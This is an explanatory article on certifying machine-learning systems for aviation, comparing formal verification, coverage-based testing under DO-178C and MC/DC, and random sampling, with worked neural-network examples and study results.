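# Completeness versus efficiency in testing and verifying machine-learning systems for certification

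## What does certification ask of a machine-learning system?

Certification is an authority's finding, before a product enters use, that the product meets its stated requirements. Regulators of aircraft and road vehicles both rely on it. The maker supplies evidence, and the authority judges whether it is good enough. Machine learning makes that evidence harder to produce. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them, and engineers can rarely predict from reading those rules what the system will do on a new input. They can try to prove that the system behaves correctly on a whole set of inputs, run it on random samples, or choose tests that exercise it systematically. Proof leaves the least unchecked but usually takes the most resources. Much of the work on certifying these systems concerns how much completeness to give up for a given gain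 in efficiency.

### What the authority decides

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, start from a general definition of certification as a third party's written confirmation that a product, process or service meets its requirements. In American aviation, the third party is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the written confirmation for an airplane's design is a type certificate. According to the FAA's March 2026 notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, the applicant first shows that the design complies with every applicable regulation and tells the FAA how it showed this. The FAA then examines the material, and the applicant is entitled to the certificate only if the FAA itself finds that the design complies and has no unsafe features. The applicant and the FAA may agree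 early on a plan with dates for tests and hazard analyses, so that the FAA can review evidence as it comes in.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, has used a small neural network to explore how equipment inside the airplane might be approved. The company's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, and the network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes what Collins gave the FAA (Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account). Collins described the network's architecture and its operational design domain (the conditions in which it should work), documented where the training data came from and how the training ran, and supplied test results against the function's requirements for accuracy and reliability.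 Because the pilot makes the decision, the function is rated at design assurance level D, the second lowest of aviation's five grades of criticality.

The FAA and Collins then recorded in an "issue paper" how evidence of this kind could satisfy the airworthiness rules. That agreement settles what will count as evidence but does not by itself approve a product. Collins engineer Kyle Ford told an industry panel that it still took more than a year of direct work with the FAA (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The function offered pilots nothing new, and Collins chose it to test the certification path.

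Ford also stressed that Collins freezes the network after training, so the same input always gives the same output. If the network kept learning in flight, test results from before approval would mean little. Those results must also hold when the network moves from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware, where Bezzecchi and colleagues warn of subtle discrepancies. Freezing makes the network's behaviour repeatable, but its behaviour on an untested input remains unknown unless someone has proved something about it.

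### What a trained network computes

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, or the speeds and positions of two aircraft. Each unit in a later layer, or neuron, multiplies the values from the layer before by fixed numbers called weights, adds them up, and adds a constant called the bias:

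$$u = b + \sum_h w_h v_h$$

In the hidden layers, which lie between the input and output, most networks studied in verification research then apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $v = \max(0, u)$, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is active if its sum passes through unchanged and inactive if the ReLU replaces it with zero. The output layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it holds one score for each possible label, and the network's output label is the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples.

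*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, two hidden layers of three neurons, and no biases. The sums in the first hidden layer are $4x_1 + x_2$, $-2x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$. For the input (0, 1) they are 1, −2 and 1, so the second neuron is inactive and the layer outputs 1, 0 and 1. The sums in the second hidden layer are then 3, −2 and 8, so its second neuron is also inactive.

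For other inputs the pattern changes. The third neuron of the first layer is active when $x_2$ is at least as large as $x_1$ and inactive otherwise, so the line $x_1 = x_2$ divides the square of possible inputs in two. Within each region where no neuron switches, the network computes a linear function. Each additional neuron that can switch may double the number of regions, and a practical network has far more than six neurons.

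### Properties, specifications and oracles

A property is one checkable statement about a network's inputs and outputs. A specification is a statement of correct behaviour precise enough to check an output against, and a property usually captures only part of it. A specification is feasible for the cruise-altitude function because the older algorithm can supply the right answer for any input. There is no comparable algorithm for image recognition, where Huang and colleagues define an error as a label that differs from the one a human would choose. That definition is clear enough, but applying it means asking someone about each image.

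Whatever decides whether the output on a test is right is the test oracle. It can be an older program, a human expert, or a rule that follows from a property. The property that researchers use most often for this purpose is local robustness, which requires a network's decision to stay the same for every input within a set distance of a given input. Write $f_j(x)$ for the score that the network gives label $j$ on input $x$. The network is locally robust around $x$ up to distance $d$ if

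$$\text{for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } \|\hat{x} - x\|_p \le d: \quad \arg\max_j f_j(\hat{x}) = \arg\max_j f_j(x)$$

Here $\arg\max_j$ picks out the label with the highest score, and $p$ determines how distance is measured. With $p = \infty$, the distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, so for an image with brightness between 0 and 1, $d = 0.01$ allows every pixel to change by up to a hundredth. With $p = 2$, it is straight-line distance. The choice of measure affects which changes count as small. Huang and colleagues show a traffic image in which changing one pixel turned the network's answer from green light to red light. That is the smallest possible change when counted in pixels, but changing one pixel from black to white is the largest possible change under the $p = \infty$ measure.

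Local robustness is popular because it needs so little specification. Nobody has to define what a red light looks like, only to require that two nearly identical pictures get the same label. This also gives testers a simple oracle, since a test image within distance $d$ of a correctly labelled one should get the same label as its neighbour. All the testing methods that Huang and colleagues surveyed relate to this property. However, a network that mislabels $x$ can be robust around $x$ and wrong throughout that region. Local robustness for a small $d$ also leaves out many larger changes that should make no difference. Huang and colleagues cite a driving network that steered left instead of right once researchers added rain to the scene. A human driver would have held the same course, but rain alters many pixels at once, so a proof for a small $d$ would not cover it.

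### Sound and complete verifiers

Testing checks inputs one at a time, while verification determines whether a property holds for all inputs in a set, such as all images within distance $d$ of a given one. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the usual property for classifiers as keeping the same label across the set. A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it does not. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves each property it checks or finds a counterexample.

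The small network shows the difference. Take the middle sum of its second hidden layer, which came to −2 for the input (0, 1), and treat it as the output. Written out in full it is

$$3(4x_1 + x_2) - 5\max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$$

Suppose the property is that this output never falls below −3, which is true because its lowest value is −2. A fast verifier might compute a range for each neuron separately. The first neuron lies between 0 and 5 and the third between 0 and 1, so the output cannot be lower than 3 × 0 − 5 × 1 = −5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, so the verifier has to return "don't know". The bound is loose because the first neuron is 0 only at the input (0, 0) and the third is 1 only at (0, 1), so no input produces both values. This verifier is sound but incomplete. *FAME* (2026) describes the same outcome for this type of verifier in general, where over-approximation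 prevents the tool from proving a true property.

A complete verifier could instead prove the property by splitting the inputs along the line $x_1 = x_2$ and finding the exact minimum on each side, which is −2 on one and 0 on the other. If the question were whether the output stays above −1, the same procedure would return (0, 1) as a counterexample, while the fast verifier would again return "don't know". The splitting takes extra computation, however. Complete verifiers in principle examine every pattern of active and inactive neurons, as *E-Globe* (2026) explains, and they scale poorly to large networks.

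Soundness and completeness describe a verifier's design, and a working tool can fall short of its design. Soundness is hard to check from outside because hard problems often have no independent answer to compare with a tool's reported proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark for checking it. Every property in the benchmark is false, so a tool that reports a proof very likely has a bug. The designers placed some of the counterexamples where standard search methods have trouble finding them. A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gave each tool 900 seconds per problem, and more than half of the inconclusive verdicts came from tools that ran out of time. Tools also returned some wrong verdicts, nearly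 all within the first few seconds.

### Four meanings of completeness

Certification documents and research papers use "complete" for at least three other things besides verifiers, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A complete verifier proves or disproves every property it is given. It can prove local robustness around a thousand images even if nobody has checked whether their labels are right or whether the images resemble what the system will encounter in use.

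A test suite is complete when it has exercised everything on a list called a coverage criterion. For conventional software, the list comes from the program's structure, such as its statements and branches. Such lists can be less useful for neural networks because every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can then score 100%. A suite with a perfect score may therefore have tried almost none of the possible inputs.

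A specification is complete when it states all the behaviour that the system should show. Tambon and colleagues describe an FAA proposal that makes this a condition of approval. Under the condition, called "intent", the defined behaviour must be "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior". They also conclude from a road-vehicle standard on intended functionality that a learned system can work as its developers trained it to but not as they intended. Even if the specification is flawless, a network can violate it on any input that nobody has tested or covered with a proof.

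Data are complete when they cover the operating conditions. Aviation regulators have particularly emphasized this sense of completeness. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), shifts the assurance process towards the correctness and completeness of the data. This is part of what it calls learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence that errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected.

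Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn data completeness into a number. They divide the range of each operating condition into bins, form all combinations of bins, and strike out those that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety. The score is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{remaining combinations that contain at least one data point}}{\text{all remaining combinations}}$$

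and the data are complete only if it equals 1. Their example is a system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. With 100 bins for the relative altitude of the other aircraft, 32 for the pilot's own rate of climb or descent and 60 for the seconds left until closest approach, these three conditions alone give 192,000 combinations, and the system has five. Striking out combinations shrank the space by roughly 60%. A score of 1 still shows only that some scenario fell into every remaining combination, and the network may have given the wrong advice in any of them.

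### What evidence costs

A piece of evidence is efficient if it needs little computing time, few test runs and little human labelling. Evidence that needs little of one may need a lot of another. A local robustness proof needs only one label, because the label on $x$ serves for the infinitely many inputs around it, but it can take a very long time to compute. At up to 900 seconds each, proof attempts around 10,000 test images would keep one machine busy for up to 104 days. Some would end without an answer, and the finished proofs would cover only a small neighbourhood of each image. Running the network on 10,000 new images takes little computing, but if the oracle is a person, someone has to label all of them.

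Verification algorithms have improved, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* reports rapid recent gains in the size of network they can handle. The problem is still NP-hard in general, so no known method avoids a steep growth in computing time on the worst cases. Huang and colleagues present testing as a partial solution that gives up provable guarantees. Stefani and colleagues add that as the number of operating conditions grows, sampling leaves vast regions of the space unexplored and brute-force simulation becomes infeasible. Manufacturers applying for certification therefore usually have to submit evidence that leaves some inputs unchecked, because covering every input is impractical.

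## How is conventional software certified without testing every input?

Airliner software has too many possible inputs to test them all. Authorities approve it based on a finite set of tests because the developer can show where each test came from and what each piece of code is for. The rules are in DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The FAA and EASA accept it as a way to show that airborne software complies with airworthiness regulations.

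### Requirements first

Work under DO-178C starts from written requirements. Engineers analyse what could go wrong in the whole aircraft system and use the results to set the software's requirements and its level, from A to E. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* spells out reasoning that the standard leaves implicit. If the requirements cover everything that safety depends on, software that meets them all is safe enough, so the developer only has to show that the software meets them. DO-178C assumes the requirements are complete and relies on other standards to ensure this. Holloway therefore agrees with the common remark that DO-178C is not, strictly, a safety standard.

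When Holloway wrote in 2012, nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The software's requirements wrongly allowed this, and DO-178C assumes that requirements are correct.

Developers break the high-level requirements into low-level ones, detailed enough to write code from, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. Testers then write tests from the requirements. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains this process for DO-178B, and its successor, DO-178C, largely keeps it. Every requirement needs tests for both normal and abnormal inputs. At level D this applies only to the high-level requirements, while levels A to C include the low-level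 ones too. Each requirement also supplies the expected result, so every test has an oracle.

One test can stand for many inputs because a program's branches divide the inputs into groups, and the program handles every input in a group the same way. If a program only checks whether a speed exceeds 250, 260 and 300 lead to the same result. A tester who tries a value on each side of the limit and one exactly on it has good reason to expect the program to handle other speeds correctly.

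### Finding what the tests left out

A suite can test every requirement and still leave code unexercised. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to monitor a stop light. One programmer's code might report red when the red lamp is lit, and another's when neither green nor yellow is lit. A tester who knows only the requirement might try a red light and a green one. Those two tests are enough for the first program but not for the second, because neither test lights the yellow lamp, and a version that ignored yellow would also pass.

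DO-178C therefore requires structural coverage analysis at levels A to C. After running the requirements-based tests, the developer measures which parts of the code they exercised and explains every gap. If the tests missed part of a requirement, the tester adds a test. If the code does something necessary that the requirements omit, the developer adds the requirement and tests against it. Code that serves no requirement must be removed, unless the developer included it for another configuration and can show that it will not run in this one. Such code may be harmless dead code, which can never run, or an unintended function that could affect safety. Requirements-based tests alone might never reveal it, because testers derive them from the requirements.

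Any added test must also come from a requirement. A tester who writes tests by reading the code cannot notice a requirement that nobody implemented, and tends to accept the code's output as correct. For the same reason, Holloway and Hayhurst et al. both object to the phrase "MC/DC testing", because MC/DC, like the other coverage criteria, measures a test suite and is not a way of writing one.

The coverage that the tests must reach depends on the level:

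| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | MC/DC: decision coverage, plus evidence that each condition can change its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous: possible serious or fatal injuries | Decision coverage: every decision comes out both true and false |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or much higher crew workload | Statement coverage: every statement runs at least once |
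| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None, and no other objectives either |

Holloway found little justification for the coverage criteria chosen for levels B and C. According to the official rationale, the committee simply deemed statement coverage satisfactory for level C and decision coverage sufficient for the greater hazard at level B. The rationale explains the choice of MC/DC in more detail. The committee wanted developers to explore the logic of level A software fully but recognised that testing every combination of conditions was impractical, so it chose a technique from hardware testing that three aircraft programmes had already applied to software.

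### MC/DC on one decision

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the criterion with this decision, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and":

$$\big((a > 3) \lor (b = 0)\big) \land (c \neq 4)$$

It has three conditions, each of which can be true or false, so there are eight combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Example values | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
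|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 0, b = 0, c = 4 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | a = 5, b = 1, c = 0 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | a = 0, b = 0, c = 0 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and the decision changes, so this condition alone can change the outcome. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 for c ≠ 4.

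Levels B and C would need fewer tests. If the program does something only when the decision is true, test 2 alone gives statement coverage. Tests 1 and 2 together give decision coverage, but a program that checked only whether a > 3 would pass both, though it would fail test 4.

A decision with $n$ conditions that vary independently has $2^n$ combinations, while MC/DC needs at least $n + 1$ tests. The difference is small for three conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five pieces of level A avionics equipment from 1995. Of about 20,000 expressions, 81% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests per second. MC/DC might need as few as 37 tests, which would take less than half a second.

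The four tests can miss mistakes. Suppose the programmer used an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two conditions holds, instead of the ordinary "or". All four tests would still pass, because the two programs differ only when all three conditions are true. The tests would also pass if the programmer wrote a > 2 instead of a > 3, since they only use the values 0 and 5 for a. A test at a = 3 could catch this mistake, but a tester would choose that value because of the requirement, not because of MC/DC. Testing all eight combinations of conditions would not guarantee a test at a = 3 either. Testing every input would take $2^{96}$ tests if a, b and c are 32-bit integers.

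Even so, many developers in an industry survey called the criterion difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant, as Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Full coverage of the source code also does not guarantee full coverage of the compiled machine code. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement may reach 75% or less of the machine code statements. At level A, the developer must separately verify any machine code that does not trace back to the source.

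### When proof can replace tests

Holloway points out that DO-178C lets an applicant propose alternatives to the activities it describes, if the certification authority agrees. One of its supplements, DO-333, provides alternatives that use formal methods, which include mathematical proof that a program meets a requirement. A developer can use proof instead of tests for some objectives if the method is sound, the requirement is precise enough to state in logic, and the developer justifies whatever the proof assumes about the inputs.

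One proof could cover all $2^{96}$ inputs to the decision above, and it would fail if the code contained either of the mistakes that the four tests miss. Structural coverage means little without tests, so the developer has to show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing extra. If the proof concerns the source code, the developer must also show that the result still holds after compilation. Tests on the real hardware are still necessary because a proof about a program does not establish that the processor and surrounding equipment behave as the proof assumes.

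Proof covers the inputs that tests leave out, but it relies on the requirements just as much as testing does, because a program can be proven to meet a wrong requirement.

### Coverage and fault detection

DO-178C uses coverage to find gaps in a test suite, but a high score does not necessarily mean that the suite would detect most faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined this relationship in five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests from those written by the programs' developers. To measure effectiveness, they made thousands of copies of each program, each with one small deliberate error (a "mutant"), and counted how many each suite detected.

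Larger suites cover more code and detect more mutants, so the two rise together even if coverage itself contributes nothing. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the link with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if coverage and mutants detected rank the suites in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. When they ignored size, τ lay between 0.79 and 0.95. When they compared only suites of the same size, τ always fell. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell to almost zero. The kind of coverage hardly mattered, and statement coverage predicted effectiveness about as well as a criterion even stricter than MC/DC.

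Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that the MC/DC requirement for aircraft software may add expense without improving quality. Their data support this only weakly, because DO-178C requires full coverage and none of the developers' full suites exceeded 91% statement coverage or 70% on the strictest criterion. The random suites were subsets of these. Several earlier studies found that fault detection improved noticeably only at high coverage. Researchers also disagree about how to account for suite size. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, returned to the question by comparing coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing, and proposed a way to estimate how likely a suite that meets a criterion is to detect a given fault.

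*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, came closer to the conditions of certification. It studied four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins (two parts of a cockpit display manager and two parts of a flight guidance system), a NASA model of a shuttle docking with the space station, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. A model checker, which searches the states that a system can reach, generated tests to satisfy a coverage criterion. The researchers removed redundant tests and compared the reduced suites with random suites of the same size on up to 250 mutants per system. The table gives the median percentage of mutants detected when the oracle checked only the system's outputs. Observable MC/DC is stricter than MC/DC because it also requires each condition's effect to reach an output.

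| System | MC/DC suite | Random, same size | Observable MC/DC suite | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 90.1 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 97.5 | 77.4 |
| Display manager 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| Display manager 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 2.0 |
| Infusion manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 43.3 | 12.1 |
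| Infusion alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 58.3 | 15.4 |

On all four avionics systems, the suites built for MC/DC detected fewer faults than random ones. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision, but later calculations may discard that outcome before it affects any output. A test can therefore count towards coverage without revealing an error in the condition. Observable MC/DC also requires the condition's effect to reach an output. On the first display manager, it detected 90.5% of faults, up from 18.6% under MC/DC, though with larger suites. On the three non-avionics systems, random inputs reached much less of the program's logic, so tests aimed at unexercised code detected clearly more faults. Even there, the MC/DC suites missed more than half of the faults.

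Gay and colleagues also tried the reverse order, generating random tests first and then keeping a subset that preserved the full set's MC/DC coverage. On the avionics systems, these subsets detected 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points more of the mutants than purely random suites of the same size. This is closer to how DO-178C uses coverage, as a check on existing tests, although tests written from requirements may behave differently from random ones. The results fit Holloway's reading of the standard, in which coverage helps locate untested code, but the evidence that the code is right has to come from comparing its behaviour with the requirements.

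### What fails for a trained network

A trained network has no detailed requirements of this kind. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from an industry research project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, concluded that machine learning removes the foundation of the current approach for individual pieces of software. Developers can still write a requirement for the whole function, such as a minimum accuracy, but they cannot break it down into low-level requirements from which someone could write the weights. Training data take the place of those requirements, but they give the right answer for only some inputs, and AVSI notes that nothing guarantees that they are complete or even representative. For tasks such as recognising a pedestrian, nobody knows how to write the full specification that the data are supposed to replace.

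Tracing also fails for neural networks. In the earlier two-input network, the first hidden neuron computes $4x_1 + x_2$, and no requirement explains why that weight is 4. Changing it to 5 would alter every sum in the next layer for every input with $x_1$ above zero, so the weight has no separate function that a reviewer could check. Under DO-178C, developers must remove code that serves no requirement, but they cannot simply delete an unintended behaviour from a network, because it may be spread over thousands of weights that also produce the intended behaviour.

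Structural coverage measures little in a neural network, because the code that runs the network is a short set of loops that multiply, add and apply the ReLU, with the weights stored as data. Suppose the code for the small network has a single decision inside those loops, which checks whether a neuron's sum is positive. For the input (0, 1), the sums in the first hidden layer are 1, −2 and 1, so the decision comes out both true and false. Each loop's continuation test also comes out both ways, because the loop runs and then stops. This one input therefore achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. It would do so even if every weight were wrong, provided that some sums were positive and others were not. Sun and colleagues point out that a network's control flow does not represent what it learned in training, and they propose criteria that count changes in neurons instead of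 branches.

A network's neurons sort inputs into regions, much as branches in conventional code sort them into groups. However, a practical network has far too many regions to test one input from each, and no requirement specifies what should happen in any particular region. A correct answer for one input therefore gives much less reason to trust the rest than it would in conventional software.

These losses also affect how engineers protect the aircraft against failures. AVSI explains that in conventional safety assessments, engineers assign no failure rate to software. They assume that development at the right level has made a dangerous design error sufficiently unlikely, and they run the same software on several independent computers to guard against hardware faults. If the software is a neural network with an undetected error, every copy will give the same wrong answer, so AVSI warns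 that such redundancy may need rethinking.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns prepared with EUROCAE, assessed whether existing aviation standards for software, hardware and whole systems suit machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it also concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The problems it raised included missing requirements and tracing, and the difficulty of joining a component whose performance is described in probabilities to conventional equipment that requires definite behaviour. The working group that prepared the statement has been drafting a machine-learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to fill the gap.

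### What still carries over

AVSI calls the existing guidance "necessary but insufficient", though it covers much of the work. The code that runs the network on an aircraft computer has a complete specification, because once training ends and the weights are fixed, the formulas for each layer determine what the code should output for every input. Developers can write requirements for the multiplication, the addition, the ReLU and the order of the layers, trace the code to them and test it under DO-178C. DO-254, the corresponding standard for electronic hardware, covers any special chips. Testers can also use the trained network as an oracle by running the same input on the training computer and the aircraft computer and comparing the outputs.

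A neural network's outputs on the aircraft may not exactly match its outputs on the training computer. Aircraft computers have less capacity, and developers may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. The resulting rounding errors are usually small, but if two labels have almost equal scores, a small error can change which label the network chooses. Developers therefore need a requirement for how far the outputs may differ, and they need to test inputs that produce near-ties as well as typical inputs. They can also check that the weights on the aircraft are exactly the approved ones, since DO-178C already has rules for verifying data files that change a program's behaviour without changing its code.

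Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can judge how faithfully the installed version reproduces the trained network only after integrating it into the wider system. AVSI recommends reserving a separate set of data for that stage, which the developers have not used to train the network or choose its design. Passing this test is good evidence that the aircraft computer accurately reproduces the trained network, including any mistakes the network learned.

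## Why is testing called a middle path between verification and sampling?

Developers need evidence that a trained network behaves correctly, and researchers often recommend systematic testing as a compromise between proof and random sampling. Huang and colleagues similarly write in their survey that network testing balances completeness and efficiency, much as conventional software testing does compared with software verification.

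Their main reason is that proof takes too much computation for large networks. When they wrote, verifiers that computed approximate bounds could handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while leading networks had millions. Testing mostly involves running the network, which is feasible at any size developers can use. Tests don't provide provable guarantees, but they can find counterexamples or contribute to an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

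Sun and colleagues describe their work as a balance, but they compare coverage criteria with each other, not with random sampling. Neuron coverage, the share of hidden neurons that at least one test activates, can reach 100% with a few inputs. Safety coverage requires a test in every small region of the input space, and reaching 100% is NP-hard. The criteria Sun and colleagues propose are intermediate in difficulty, harder to satisfy than neuron coverage but still practical. This does not imply that a network that passes them is safer than one that passes random tests.

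### One fault, five methods

A network with one input and three hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods. The input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

$$y = 2000\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5005) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.501)\big)$$

The requirement is that $y \le 0.5$ for every input. The three neurons switch on one after another as $x$ increases, which divides the inputs into four pieces:

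| Inputs | Active neurons | Output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.5005 | First | 2000(x − 0.5) | 1 |
| 0.5005 to 0.501 | First and second | 2000(0.501 − x) | 1 |
| 0.501 to 1 | All three | 0 | 0 |

The output is therefore zero except for a narrow spike, and it breaks the requirement only for inputs between 0.50025 and 0.50075, which is one two-thousandth of the input range.

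**Random sampling.** If a tester draws inputs uniformly, each input has a probability of $r = 0.0005$ of landing in the faulty range. The probability that $N$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-r)^N$, which is about 61% for 1,000 samples and 5% for 6,000. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) uses the same formula for random tests of simulation programs written by language models.

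At $x = 1$, the three hidden neurons output 0.5, 0.4995 and 0.499, so all are active. The network outputs 0, which meets the requirement. This single test achieves 100% neuron coverage but misses the fault.

Huang and colleagues define safety coverage by grouping inputs that activate the same neurons, which in this network gives the four pieces in the table. If a tester picks one input at random from each piece, the tests in the two outer pieces always pass. Half of the inputs in each middle piece break the requirement, so the probability that both of those tests miss the fault is 1/4. Random sampling over the whole range would need about 2,770 tests to have the same chance of finding the fault as these four.

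The output is linear within each piece, so its highest value there is at one of the ends. A complete verifier can therefore solve the problem exactly by checking the ends of all four pieces. It finds $y = 1$ at $x = 0.5005$, which is a counterexample.

The fast verifier described earlier uses interval bounds, computing a range for each hidden neuron separately. The first neuron lies between 0 and 0.5, the second between 0 and 0.4995, and the third between 0 and 0.499. The highest output consistent with these ranges is 2000 × (0.5 − 0 + 0.499) = 1998. As before, the bound is correct but too loose to be conclusive.

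Testing inside each piece gives the middle path its best result here. Knowing the network's structure lets the tester look where a random sample would rarely land. But the tester has to find the pieces first, and then an exact answer takes little extra work. Larger networks also have far too many pieces to test each one. In the slides *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Xiaowei Huang, the survey's first author, gives an example with more than $2^{10,000}$ possible patterns of active neurons.

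### Searching where faults are likely

Since testers cannot check every piece of a large network, they need a clue about where to look. Huang and colleagues report from early work on adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that change a network's answer) that faults near a correctly classified image can be so rare that randomly changing the image seldom reveals them. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) directed their search towards visually prominent parts of each image, without needing access to the network's weights.

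Wicker and colleagues tried the search on a network that had won a public contest to classify traffic lights in dashboard camera images, with an accuracy above 90%. Each image consists of 37,632 numbers. Across 1,000 images, changing an average of 4.85 of these numbers changed the network's classification, and the search took about 0.3 seconds per image. The researchers then looked for changes that would make the network classify an image as green, and succeeded for all of the roughly 500 images that it did not already classify that way.

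Testing can find faults with little computation, and a counterexample from a test is as conclusive as one from a verifier, since anyone can run the network on it and see the wrong answer. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. The search that Wicker and colleagues designed would eventually cover every combination of changes it allows, but they put the number of possibilities at roughly $1000^{20}$ for small images and $50{,}000^{100}$ for the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. In practice they stop the search after a time limit or a run of attempts without improvement.

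### When tests become a proof

Wicker and colleagues show that tests, like verification, can cover every input in a range, if the tester knows how fast the output can change. A number $L$ with this property is called a Lipschitz constant, and for a network with one input it is a bound on the steepness of the slope:

$$|y(x) - y(x')| \le L\,|x - x'|$$

Suppose a tester knows that a network's slope never exceeds 2,000 in either direction, but does not know whether it meets the requirement $y \le 0.5$. The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into 2,000 equal cells and tests the centre of each. Each cell is 0.0005 wide, so no input is more than 0.00025 from a tested one. If every tested output is 0, then for any input

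$$y \le 0 + 2000 \times 0.00025 = 0.5$$

and the 2,000 tests prove the requirement. For the faulty network, 1,998 of the tests return 0, but those at 0.50025 and 0.50075 return exactly 0.5. Both outputs are acceptable in themselves. They leave no margin for the rest of their cells, however, so the proof fails there. Splitting the first of these cells in half and testing the new centres gives an output of 0.75 at $x = 0.500375$, which reveals the fault. Wicker and colleagues propose the same procedure in general, with finer and finer steps until the tester has either a counterexample or a proof.

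For classifiers, Wicker and colleagues compare the slope of the network's confidence in a label with $\ell$, the smallest change in confidence that can accompany a change of label. If every image is close enough to a tested image that the confidence changes by less than $\ell$ between them, the two must have the same label. But two images on either side of a boundary between labels can have almost the same confidence, so if pixels can take any value in a continuous range, $\ell$ is zero and the condition cannot be met. They suggest estimating $\ell$ from training and test images or calculating it with a verifier. An estimate from examples may be too high, which would invalidate the proof. Measuring the margin at each tested point, as in the one-input example, avoids this problem.

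In one respect this makes networks easier to test than conventional programs. A program can treat a single input value differently from all its neighbours, so tests could miss the error however closely they were spaced, whereas a ReLU network's output cannot jump. Aguilar Martín proves a general form of this result, in which a limit on slope sets a minimum size for any error of a given height. In the one-input network, a spike that reaches 1 must exceed 0.5 over a width of at least 0.0005, unless it is at the edge of the input range. The limit also helps random sampling, since it rules out narrower spikes of that height. But 6,000 random samples would still miss the spike 5% of the time, while 2,000 evenly spaced tests are certain to find it. A spike that only just exceeds 0.5 can still be arbitrarily narrow.

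### What the proof costs

The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With $d$ inputs, the same spacing in every direction requires $2000^d$ tests, if the slope limit applies to the largest change in any single input. Two inputs need 4 million tests, and five, as in the collision-avoidance system described earlier, need $3.2 \times 10^{16}$, which would take about 1,000 years at a million tests per second. *ModelGuard* (2021) applies the same kind of grid to checking models while they run, finds that it becomes prohibitively large, and instead uses a method that bounds coverage only with a certain probability.

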